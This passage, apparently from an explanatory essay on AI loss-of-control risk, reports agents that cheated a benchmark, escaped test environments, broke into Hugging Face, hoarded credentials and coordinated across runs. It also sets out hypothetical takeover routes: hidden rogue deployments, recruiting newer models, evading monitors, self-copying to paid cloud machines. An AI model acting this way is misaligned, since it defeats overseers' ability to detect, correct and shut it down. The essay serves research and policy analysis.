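The remedy works by raising *v*. But more capable agents will also have a higher *s*, and nothing guarantees that *v* will rise with it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a bid for power *easy* when it is highly likely to succeed, and thinks people should also worry about bids that aren't. An agent whose legitimate options are poor enough may attempt a bid that is unlikely to succeed.

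The inequality describes an agent that calculates sensibly, and real agents may not. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could give models a tendency to seek power even when it serves no further goal. A model might be very good at well-defined tasks such as hacking but bad at judging whether they advance a larger plan. It could then succeed at dangerous actions that were part of a plan with no real chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than rational power-seeking. The July agents showed a similar lack of judgement when they broke into a company to find out about a check that did not exist, but they are only a partial example because they had a purpose.

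### Why longer tasks might lead to longer plans

Power is only worth gaining if the agent, or something else with the same aim, will be around to use it. That is more likely when tasks are longer.

Suppose an agent needs an hour to get itself permanent access to a restricted database. Without it, each query has to go through a colleague and takes five minutes longer, so the agent needs 12 queries to make up the hour. On an afternoon's job with three queries, getting access would lose the agent 45 minutes overall. On a two-week job with 60 queries, it would save four hours overall. If training rewards speed, it will discourage the habit of securing access first on short jobs and encourage it on long ones.

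A good engineer also sets up her accounts and tools before she starts a big project, so this is not sinister in itself. But a grader that checks only for completion gives no credit for asking permission first, and taking access without it may well be faster. OpenAI's finding that training reinforced the probing of hidden files suggests this is a practical problem.

An aim also has to carry over from one task to the next, as habits that work on almost every task tend to do when training is varied. The agents in July gave some sign of this when they relentlessly pursued a high score on a test that had no effect on their training and so could not have earned them any reward. Cotra does not find this surprising, because a model that tried only during training would be useless to customers, and its developer would start again until it had one that kept trying. Commercial pressure therefore favours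 aims that persist after training.

The carry-over extended beyond hacking tasks. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra mentioned a biology task from OpenAI's account in which the agent also escaped its test environment and cheated when a tool it needed was missing or broken. The investigators found no particular evidence that ExploitGym's hacking theme had encouraged the attack, and the impossible tasks seemed to matter much more.

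Projects can also outlast the agents that work on them. The agent that set up the main message board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then sent hundreds of assignments to others. According to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model found the old messages on 19 July and took the work further. The messages kept the project going, so none of these agents had to want anything for longer than its own run.

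OpenAI also noticed that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks. They were instead collecting access, login details and information that might be useful to the collective, and one observed, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". This shift from working on the test to gathering the means of passing it is the closest the incident came to step 5. It lasted a few days at most in the period the investigators studied, so it is hard to say whether it would have continued.

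### An aim can end with its task

The obvious argument against this is that passing ExploitGym is not a lasting aim, so an agent has no further use for an administrator's login once it has handed in its flag. The agents tracked their remaining budgets closely and planned around them. When Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July, some simply noted that their login details had stopped working, and waited or told the others. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously while it explored what it could do.

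This objection is strong as long as tasks end. An agent that seeks only a high score on its present job has no reason to prepare for the next one, however clever it is. If it learns that a break-in will make its work count as a failure, it may even have a good reason to behave.

But people increasingly give agents jobs that don't end. The dental software company told its coding agent to keep the number of alerts down and never told it when to stop. As long as that instruction stands, wider access to the company's systems would help the agent follow it. In such a case, a person has given the agent a lasting aim, and training only has to make it willing to take power in pursuit of that aim, which the July agents were very willing to do.

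Cotra's second answer is that agents with temporary aims could create agents with more permanent ones. The July agents could not start new agents at will. If they had been able to, she thinks, they would probably have launched some solely to help with the cheating, and these could have kept running after the original tasks ended. Step 6 covers her account of how that could end in a takeover.

### How much does it prove to count possible goals?

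Another argument for step 5 is based on the number of possible goals. Carlsmith examined it in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, where a *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's essay, a schemer could have almost any goal, from proving theorems to filling the world with paper clips, while the intended goal is narrow. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because many more possible schemers than honest models would score well.

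In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs in 1,000 photographs could label ten new ones in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. All of these are consistent with perfect performance on the first 1,000, but only one is right. If every labeling were equally likely, we would expect about five correct answers, no better than guessing. Real networks get nearly all ten right, because training does not choose at random among everything that fits the data.

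They also doubted that a trained network contains a separate goal that could have been swapped for a different one. They saw goals as a convenient way of summarising what a system does. They put the chance that scheming would emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied in the comments that they had shown only that one should not count *behaviours*, and that one should instead count the settings of the network's internal numbers that would produce each behaviour. In a hypothetical network with 20 on-off switches, a simple rule that depends on only five of them leaves the other 15 free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, settings produce it, while only one setting produces a complicated rule that depends on all 20. Counted this way, simple rules have a huge advantage over any one complicated rule, which helps to explain why networks recognise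 new photographs.

This keeps counting usable as a method, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely. That depends on whether a goal that calls for power is simpler, for a neural network, than the goal the developer intended. "Get a high score" might be simpler than a full account of what users want. It is also simpler than "get a high score now to be free to do something else later", which needs the same understanding of the grader plus a further aim. Nobody knows how to measure how simple a goal is for a large model.

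Carlsmith put most weight on a looser version of the argument: there seem to be many ways for a schemer to arise, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have good reason to expect training to avoid them all. This version survives Belrose and Pope's criticism, but it gives no particular probability. Their 0.1% figure is hard to defend for a similar reason, since refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming almost never happens.

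Evidence about what training produces should carry more weight than either side's counting. The July agents were not schemers in Carlsmith's sense, since they openly reasoned about cheating and mostly ignored the people who might have been watching. But they are evidence against the hope that training will settle on the intended goal because it is the natural one to learn. Training seems to have produced agents that cared about the score, had a remarkably detailed picture of how they thought it worked, and would do a great deal of damage to get it. That aim was unintended and fairly consistent, but so far pursuing it has not required lasting power.

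### What would tell the views apart

The different interpretations of what happened in July make different predictions about an agent that has nothing left to gain from its task. Researchers could test these predictions by putting agents in a sealed environment, with no real systems in it, where they could gain wider access but were forbidden to. Some agents would get an achievable task, some would get an impossible one, and some would be told that they had already passed but could keep working until their budget ran out. If agents' aims end with their tasks, the agents that had passed should stop collecting access. If they kept collecting it, or stored it where later agents could find it, that would be the first good evidence of a lasting aim that nobody had given them.

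A harder test would ask an agent with a good chance of passing to give up that chance to help others. With the numbers used earlier, an agent with an 80% chance should refuse unless it values each of the others' success at more than a quarter of its own. If many agents accepted, having nothing to lose could no longer explain their altruism.

If Misra is right that agents attacked Hugging Face because training had rewarded probing and communication, removing those rewards should remove the behaviour, even on kinds of task that the new training didn't cover. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task even when they encounter persuasive peers or exposed passwords. If the next models behave well only in situations that resemble that training, Cotra's worry about general planning ability will look better founded.

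The test would need many runs. If none of 300 agents that had already passed went on to seek access, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 out of 10,000 agents. In July, a single agent's first message attracted more than 50 others within a few hours. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs in which no agent sought access, and the agents would have to believe that the situation was real.

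Incidents in ordinary use avoid that last problem. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Cotra says that finding out how much the hacking theme contributed to the July attack would require rerunning the test with other kinds of impossible task. But after the incident OpenAI encrypted the main model and closed it to its own researchers, so part of the opportunity to investigate has been lost.

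## How could a local failure become impossible to reverse?

Deleting the agents' programs would not have ended the July attack on Hugging Face, because the programs restarted themselves. To recover, the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main groups of servers, as Dwarkesh Patel recounts on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Step 6 of the argument requires a foothold that people can't remove this way. They might be unable to find all of it or to do without the systems it runs on.

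### Degrees of loss of control

People use "loss of control" for different kinds of events. In a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the term covers any AI system that deviates from its operators' rules, so it would include an agent that cheats on a test. To separate such cases from disasters, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research proposed three degrees of loss of control, which differ in *severity* (how many people an event harms and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to stop the harm).

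| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | A coding agent wipes a company's database after being told to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | An AI system causes electricity blackouts that start in the United States |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | Human extinction |

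Stix and colleagues put the line between the first two degrees of loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the $1 billion threshold that US officials set in 2011 for when a cyberattack on data becomes a national event, adjusted for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail for a cost estimate. The least damaging of the 12 would cost $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, and four end in human extinction. All 12 are far larger than the failures that have happened so far.

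Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two always rise together on their graph. They did this because few scenarios say how long recovery would take. But step 6 is mainly about persistence. Agents that did little damage but that nobody could remove would look harmless on this graph. A takeover that everyone survived would not fit the three degrees well either, because it could be permanent without being the greatest possible harm.

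Stix and colleagues' idea of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful here. Society is in this state when AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely. Society could be in this state for years before anything goes wrong. The first three steps of the argument describe how society might get there, and Stix and colleagues think it probably will unless companies and governments manage the pressure to delegate. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task needs and preparing emergency plans.

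### When growth outruns removal

A simple model shows what makes a foothold last. Suppose unauthorised agents multiply at a rate *g* per day, and people find and remove them at a rate *c*. If *N*₀ agents are running at the start, the number after *t* days is

*N* = *N*₀ · e^((*g* − *c*)*t*)

The agents spread only if their growth rate, *g*, is greater than the rate at which the company removes them, *c*. If 100 agents multiply at 10% a day and the company removes 15% a day, half are gone in two weeks and the last one is gone after about three months. If the company removes only 5% a day, the number doubles every two weeks and reaches 10,000 after about three months.

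In this version, the starting number doesn't affect which of the two happens. That is unrealistic, because a security team can't work ten times as fast when there are ten times as many agents. Suppose the team can remove at most 20 agents a day. The agents still grow by 10% a day, so the tipping point is 20 / 0.1, or 200 agents. A group of 150 adds 15 and loses 20 on the first day, and is gone in two weeks. A group of 250 adds 25 and loses 20 on the first day, and grows to about 1,200 in a month.

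Left alone, 150 agents become 250 in about five days. A team that could have removed them all in two weeks by starting immediately will never finish at the same pace if it starts five days late. At that pace, the team can't catch up once the number passes 200, and nobody would notice anything special on the day that happened.

The company could still take the blunter step of switching off every machine the agents might be on. Hugging Face did something similar with one group of servers. A foothold is therefore hard to reverse only if people don't know which machines to switch off, or if switching them off would do more harm than they are willing to accept.

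### From a foothold to a company

In Cotra's account, a takeover inside an AI company could begin with perhaps 100, 1,000 or 10,000 unauthorised agents using a share of the company's computing power too small to attract attention. Nobody launched them, so unlike the agents in July, they have no task to finish and no budget that runs out.

Cotra says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies train new models every few weeks, and the agents could then try to recruit each one. The group would become more capable without doing its own AI research, because the company would be paying for that research. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its research and security work to the same models. Eventually, the people who should remove the unauthorised agents would have to rely on those agents' allies to find them. In the model, *g* would rise with each generation and *c* would fall.

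In the last stage, governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems too, and the agents that control those systems can seize power by force.

In August 2026, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her explanation on 30 August makes clear that she was comparing the incident with earlier ones for scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not making a forecast. She thinks that after another jump of the same size, agents might try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment going. She expects leading agents to be *able* to set one up by about the end of February 2027. A takeover would come later, if the other stages followed.

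The stages have so little in common that it is hard to measure the distance between them. The July incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can work together on something forbidden. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, although agents based on a different model did pick up the old messages on 19 July and continue the work, and it provides no evidence about armies.

The 19 July agents were also so conspicuous after gaining administrator access that OpenAI's security team soon shut them down. Cotra doubts that this would happen reliably. She thinks that if the agents had expected people to check their work, they would probably have put as much effort into avoiding people's attention as they put into fooling the scorer, and might not have needed to be more capable to do so.

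She also thinks slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, though perhaps not enough. The extra time helps much less if the daily chance of detection is very low. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone notices, a group has a 16% chance of staying hidden for six months and less than a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year. If the daily chance is 0.1%, those figures rise to 84% and 69%.

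METR has begun to test how hard it would be to start such a deployment. According to the podcaster Wiblin (2026), a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026, pretending to be an evil version of Claude and working out how to launch a deployment of this kind without getting caught. In May, METR was planning a second round of tests within a few months.

### Christiano's version

The scenario Christiano described in November 2026 begins in the same place but is more violent. *Timelines are getting crazy short*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), summarises it as one in which a group of agents gains effective control of its company and then copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies, all far more capable than people, take over internet infrastructure and then overthrow the US government.

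Cotra's agents can wait while people hand things over to them. Christiano's agents depend more on being far more capable than anyone who opposes them, and on finding enough hardware for all their copies. A government that kept AI out of its armed forces would block the last stage of Cotra's scenario but might only slow Christiano's.

Christiano also worries about theft. He told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system but held it back for safety reasons, somebody might well steal the system or the techniques behind it. US policymakers could then have to choose between continuing work they considered dangerous and stopping while another country went on, a situation he described in his Toronto lectures, according to Gibbs. This makes a local failure harder to reverse even if the company notices it in time and wants to stop.

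A foothold doesn't have to be secret either. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People who wanted to undo this would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI systems could stop them. By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system that did not want the change. The dental company had a small version of this dependence when its engineers could no longer maintain their own code, but its agent would not have resisted a change.

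### EleutherAI's model of AI that builds AI

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the research group EleutherAI, is the most detailed attempt to quantify how a local failure inside a company could become impossible to reverse. It divides the AI work used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative work tends to produce successors that are easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee. By default, the two pools are equally good at reproducing themselves.

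EleutherAI's most important addition to growth and removal is leakage: cooperative AI, and people, sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident. The earlier model shows why this matters. If *a* new rogue agents arise by accident each day, and removal is faster than growth, their number settles at

*a* / (*c* − *g*)

With five accidents a day and a five-point margin between *c* and *g*, the number of agents settles at 100. If the margin shrinks to one point, it settles at 500. Removal still keeps the number from growing without limit, but the agents never disappear.

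EleutherAI also lets the removal rate change. The share of uncooperative work that developers can observe is *m* / (*m* + *e*), where *m* stands for everything they have built to detect misbehaviour and *e* for everything that escapes detection. *e* grows when uncooperative AI works on evasion, but even without such work it grows as AI systems become larger and more complicated. The central estimate is that developers now observe half of the uncooperative work, so an observed rate of 2.5% means a true rate of 5%.

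From that starting point, the uncooperative share rises to about 25% and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Tripling monitoring effort relative to overall AI development would keep the share below 10%, as would fixing known problems six times as fast. But without better monitoring, even extremely fast fixes could not get the share below about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't detected.

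The model shows no abrupt change when AI starts to contribute more than people to building new AI. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after that point. This is only weak support for the claim that control could be lost without a single moment of handover, because EleutherAI built the model to change smoothly. A sudden jump in leakage would produce a sudden failure in the model.

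The model also suggests that a good record is only mildly reassuring. EleutherAI ran it many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and 35% of the runs ended well. Among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's at the point when AI contributed as much as people, 60% ended well. But every run that ended well could be matched with one that ended badly, in which observed misbehaviour always stayed within two percentage points of the good run's.

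The 25% figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. That lower figure may be closer to present conditions, because an agent that rigs one test usually does nothing to make its successors rig tests, but nobody has measured what fraction of misbehaviour spreads.

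Other simplifications could push the result either way. Companies in the model don't spend more on safety when misbehaviour rises, as real ones presumably would. Fixes never hit cooperative work by mistake, and uncooperative AI evades monitoring but never attacks the cooperative AI. The comparison between remedies is probably more reliable than the percentages, and it suggests that leakage and bad behaviour's ability to reproduce itself matter more than the contest between monitoring and evasion.

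### Agents that pay their own way

Agents could also try to keep running outside the company that made them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press in a report published by ABC News that an agent could arrange to run on a cloud provider's machines. It might pay for the service itself, or someone else might be paying without knowing it was there. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. It could spread further by breaking into more machines or by getting money, for example in Bitcoin.

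By October 2026, no local failure had become impossible to reverse. Sourbut (2026) points out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own test environments, but a full escape and the infiltration of a company from inside were still hypothetical.

AI agents already have some of the abilities they would need to spread between machines. Jack Clark of Anthropic describes a test in which agents tried to copy themselves onto other machines, and about 37% of full attempts succeeded. If each copy made one such attempt a week, *g* would be about 5% a day, and defenders would have to remove the average copy within 19 days to stop the spread. Real machines may be much better protected than those in the test, and real defenders would learn from each attempt.

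In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet "with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He thought such a botnet could cause billions of dollars of damage, which would make it a bounded loss of control by Stix and colleagues' threshold. It would stay bounded if people eventually cleaned up the infected machines.

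### Hardware, rivals and armies

An escaped agent needs somewhere to run, and running a leading model takes expensive chips. If a suitable server rents for $16 an hour, a thousand of them would cost about $140 million a year, and somebody would probably ask where the money came from. Stolen computing is free, but its owners may notice slow machines or high bills. Both problems are smaller for agents hiding inside an AI company, because they are surrounded by suitable hardware that is already busy running similar programs. This is one reason to take hiding inside a company more seriously than escaping, and Cotra considers it the more likely of the two to end in a takeover.

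Escaped agents that could not improve themselves would also fall behind newer models. If task horizons keep doubling every 105 days, the newest models a year from now will have horizons about 11 times longer than a model that escaped today. Defenders would have those newer models, and Clark expects an internet full of attacking and defending agents. But other agents help only if they side with the defenders, and in July agents running on two different OpenAI models worked together. Models from separate companies might be less likely to cooperate, though no incident has tested this.

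Some experts told the Associated Press that a takeover of the internet was far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Different organisations run different systems, and a weakness in one may not exist in the next. But the same report describes how, in 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, because so many organisations relied on the same few suppliers. Still, causing such an outage is much easier than gaining lasting control of all the machines involved.

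The strongest obstacle to a local failure becoming irreversible is probably physical force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, a direct reply to Cotra, former US Army company commander Jake Steckler (2026) considers three ways AI could defeat an army: taking over the army's weapons, building its own, or getting the army's leaders to order their troops to stand down. Steckler was once responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and says that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. People operate most military equipment, and it is generally not connected to the internet.

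Steckler also thinks armed forces change too slowly to become dependent on AI by accident. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the system that commands US nuclear weapons used floppy disks until 2019. He accepts that AI could overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them, especially as people grow more alert to the danger.

This is a serious objection to the last stage of Cotra's scenario, which requires governments and militaries to depend fully on AI. It is a weaker objection to Steckler's own third possibility, because helicopters that agents can't hack are of little use against them if the crews have orders to stay on the ground, or if commanders can't agree on whether AI is causing the trouble.

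Military force could also be hard to direct at the agents alone. Soldiers could destroy a data centre, but the unauthorised agents might be using only one machine in a thousand there, while others run a hospital's records, a bank's payments and the software that schedules food deliveries. The more a country relies on such data centres, the worse the agents' behaviour would have to be before anyone ordered an attack.

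## Could control be lost even if no AI seeks power?

People could also lose control when no agent is hiding in a data centre and every AI system does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*. Their argument keeps the first three steps but doesn't require AI systems to have lasting aims or a foothold. It relies instead on the claim that institutions treat people as well as they do largely because they need them.

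This is a good reason to think that most people could lose influence, but a much weaker reason to think that everyone could, including those who own or command the AI.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, despite wars and pollution. People control them partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to treat people decently because they can't run without human help. A factory needs workers healthy enough to turn up, an army needs soldiers willing to fight, and a treasury needs people with incomes to tax. Even a dictator has to keep enough of the population fed and cooperative.

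David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Wiblin in an interview released in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." People would lose the protection of being needed if AI systems did the work and the fighting, and AI-run firms paid the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect the explicit controls to weaken too. A vote counts for less when ministers don't understand the systems that run their departments, and shoppers without wages have little influence on what companies make.

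The first organisations to adopt AI would see only benefits. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a financial firm's AI traders outperform its rivals' human traders, so the rivals adopt AI too. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The AI systems haven't disobeyed anyone, but overruling them has become too expensive for the board.

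### The economy, culture and the state

Economists have a standard reason to expect people to keep some work even if AI is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by employing him, since it leaves her more time for legal work. Duvenaud answers that dealing with people has its own costs. For example, an AI-run publisher might lose €50 waiting for a human editor to check a document that another AI could check at once for €10. The publisher would do better without the editor even if he worked for nothing. Duvenaud expects investors to respond by putting less money into universities and more into machines.

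Competition has so far limited harmful beliefs, because groups whose beliefs stopped them from working or surviving tended to lose out to other groups. Once machines do the work, a society can grow richer while its people adopt ideas that are very bad for them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson mostly criticizes the theory but considers this one of its best points. AI systems would also make most of what people read and watch, often to hold their attention.

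Loss of control could start while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use chatbots, argues that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people care about even while a person is still involved in all of it.

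Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy spread because of competition, not moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies. Citizens without jobs could not strike, so they would have to rely on protest, and if they all lived on a basic income, each group could gain mainly at another's expense. Duvenaud doubts that a government could tolerate today's level of civil disobedience if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do. A government would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since it would not need them to get to work.

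Failure in one of these areas can spread to the others. A hospital company that replaces its doctors with AI has a reason to lobby against a law requiring human doctors, and more money to do it with. It can also run advertisements that make human doctors look dangerously old-fashioned, and voters who believe the advertisements will care less about the law. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the failure starts in culture, because people get the values they use to govern everything else from culture.

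Davidson asked why the three areas wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start in fairly good condition. A co-author of the theory replied that they could easily make one another worse. Nobody has measured which is more likely, so the idea that problems spread from one area to another is plausible but not yet established.

### A state that taxes AI firms instead of wages

A hypothetical country taxes wages at 40% and company profits at 20%. AI-run firms quadruple the size of its economy, while wages fall from 60% of all income to 5%.

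| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Wages as a share of income | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Tax from wages | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 32 | 76 |
| Total revenue | 32 | 48 | 84 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 33% | 10% |

If wages are a share *s* of income, revenue as a share of the economy is

0.4 × *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)

Tax revenue falls from 32% to 21% of national income, but the government still ends up with more than two and a half times as much money. It could treat its citizens better than ever, but it would have less reason to. At the start, a general strike would cut off nearly all its revenue, because firms also need workers to make profits. At the end, a strike would threaten only about a tenth of revenue. If four AI firms paid half of the tax on profits, they would provide 45% of all revenue, and the finance minister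 would worry far more about those firms leaving than about a strike.

Citizens would still have the vote, but nobody knows how well it would protect them if almost nobody worked. Pensioners show that people who don't work can benefit from elections, but they vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day, and the state depends on those workers.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled a much smaller shift in the European Union, where most countries also tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger. If public services grow as fast as people want them to, the budget deficit rises by nearly one percentage point as a share of GDP. If governments keep services at their present level, it falls by 1.5 points. They don't predict which governments will choose. The difference of about 2.5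 points is roughly what a government could save by ignoring the demand for better services, and citizens with less bargaining power would find it harder to stop a government from doing so.

The choice gets harder if foreigners own the machines, because the country then can't tax much of the income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of Britain, where most of the lasting profit goes to the owners of AI technology as licence fees. Firms can deduct these fees from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing. A levy on AI revenue would work better.

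Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also expect taxation to shift away from labour, and suggest that governments may eventually want to tax the resources that advanced AI systems accumulate. Such taxes could keep the state solvent, but they would not restore citizens' leverage, because the money would come in whether or not citizens cooperated. Davidson suggests using AI taxes to give everyone a sum that they must invest, spending only the returns. This income wouldn't depend on each year's budget, but people would still need the state to enforce their property rights.

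### Oil states and English kings

The closest modern comparison is the *rentier state*, political scientists' term for a state that relies on oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and argues that a government funded by AI companies would likewise lose its incentive to look after its people.

The comparison with oil states works better for political influence than for living standards. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. Norway is a counterexample even on influence, since it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. That is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway still taxes wages, and every oil state still needs people to staff its hospitals and army, so none of them shows what happens when a state doesn't need its people.

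Duvenaud prefers the older case of the English aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution they owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings lost even more. Kulveit, replying to Davidson online, points out that Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors began collecting customs around the 13th century, when the king could spend the money and had a large say in the taxes, whereas today he has almost none.

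Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to them. On that reading, the history more closely resembles a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest. The example still supports the claim that formal ownership can outlast real control, but it is poor evidence that the loss would be peaceful.

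### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another gradual route to disaster that needs no power-seeking AI. In what she calls *accumulative* risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some event causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake media have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

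Small harms can add up to a large one when they weaken safeguards that back each other up. If a country has three independent safeguards against a long blackout and each has a 5% chance of failing, all three fail together once in 8,000 emergencies on average. If each safeguard's chance of failing rises to 30%, all three fail together about once in 37. A sixfold increase in each safeguard's chance of failing therefore makes the loss of all three 216 times more likely.

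Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from gradual disempowerment, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, defines gradual loss of control as accumulating disruptions that end in a critical event, then illustrates it with AI displacing human workers. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the steps are harmful from the start and end in a breakdown. In gradual disempowerment, most steps benefit whoever takes them, and the economy may be running better than ever when people have lost their say in it. Spare generators and better security would help with Kasirzadeh's scenario but do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment.

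One objection to accumulative risk is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both theories for leaving out conflict. He argues that they include feedback that speeds society's slide towards catastrophe but none that slows it, and that they show no meaningful opposition. This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the outcome as settled. But opposition does not always help the people who mount it. Duvenaud expects a great deal of protest and thinks it would be the immediate reason for governments to restrict people's freedom.

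### Owners with loyal AI

Davidson's main objection is that if AI does all the work, wages disappear but the income goes to the AI's owners, who are people. They can have their own AI invest the money, so they need not fall behind through lack of skill. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between them would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Because people would still have most of the money, everyone selling to them, including the makers of culture, would still have to please them.

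Kulveit answered that people would find it hard to own a fair share of an economy that was changing so fast. Another defender of the theory noted that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. But one reply pointed out that the same rules would keep out most AI systems, so they explain why some people would fall behind others but not why people would fall behind AI.

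A better answer is that property lasts only as long as the state protects it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. The reply was that someone who loses her savings today can still work, while someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments would have nothing left.

Kulveit also doubts that money would protect culture, because culture shapes what people want to buy. He says that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money have influenced the thinking of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. A critic replied that people might need only a little good content to resist a large amount of bad content. If 1% of AI-made media favoured human interests and was as entertaining as the rest, many people might prefer it.

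Davidson's political remedy is to give everyone an AI that represents their interests. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves and to deny citizens any AI that could organise a really effective protest. If he is right, citizens' AIs would be loyal but too weak to protect them.

### Getting richer while losing ground

People could also lose relative power without losing control. A family whose income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold is better off, even though its share of the economy is much smaller. Duvenaud accepts that things could go well for a long time, with people living in luxury while the machine economy grows. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share forever.

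He worries about things that growth can't produce more of, such as land. If a family's income grows by 3% a year while the rent on its land grows by 10%, because companies need land for data centres and solar farms, rent will rise from 5% of the family's income to all of it in about 46 years. By then its income will have nearly quadrupled. Political influence is scarce in the same way, since a larger share for one group means a smaller share for others.

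Even so, people can have a smaller share of the economy without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. A country that could still pass and enforce a law to cap land rents would not meet that condition, however small its citizens' share of the economy. So evidence of falling wages or a growing AI sector can't establish loss of control without evidence that people tried to reverse a decision and failed.

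### Misalignment or rule by a few?

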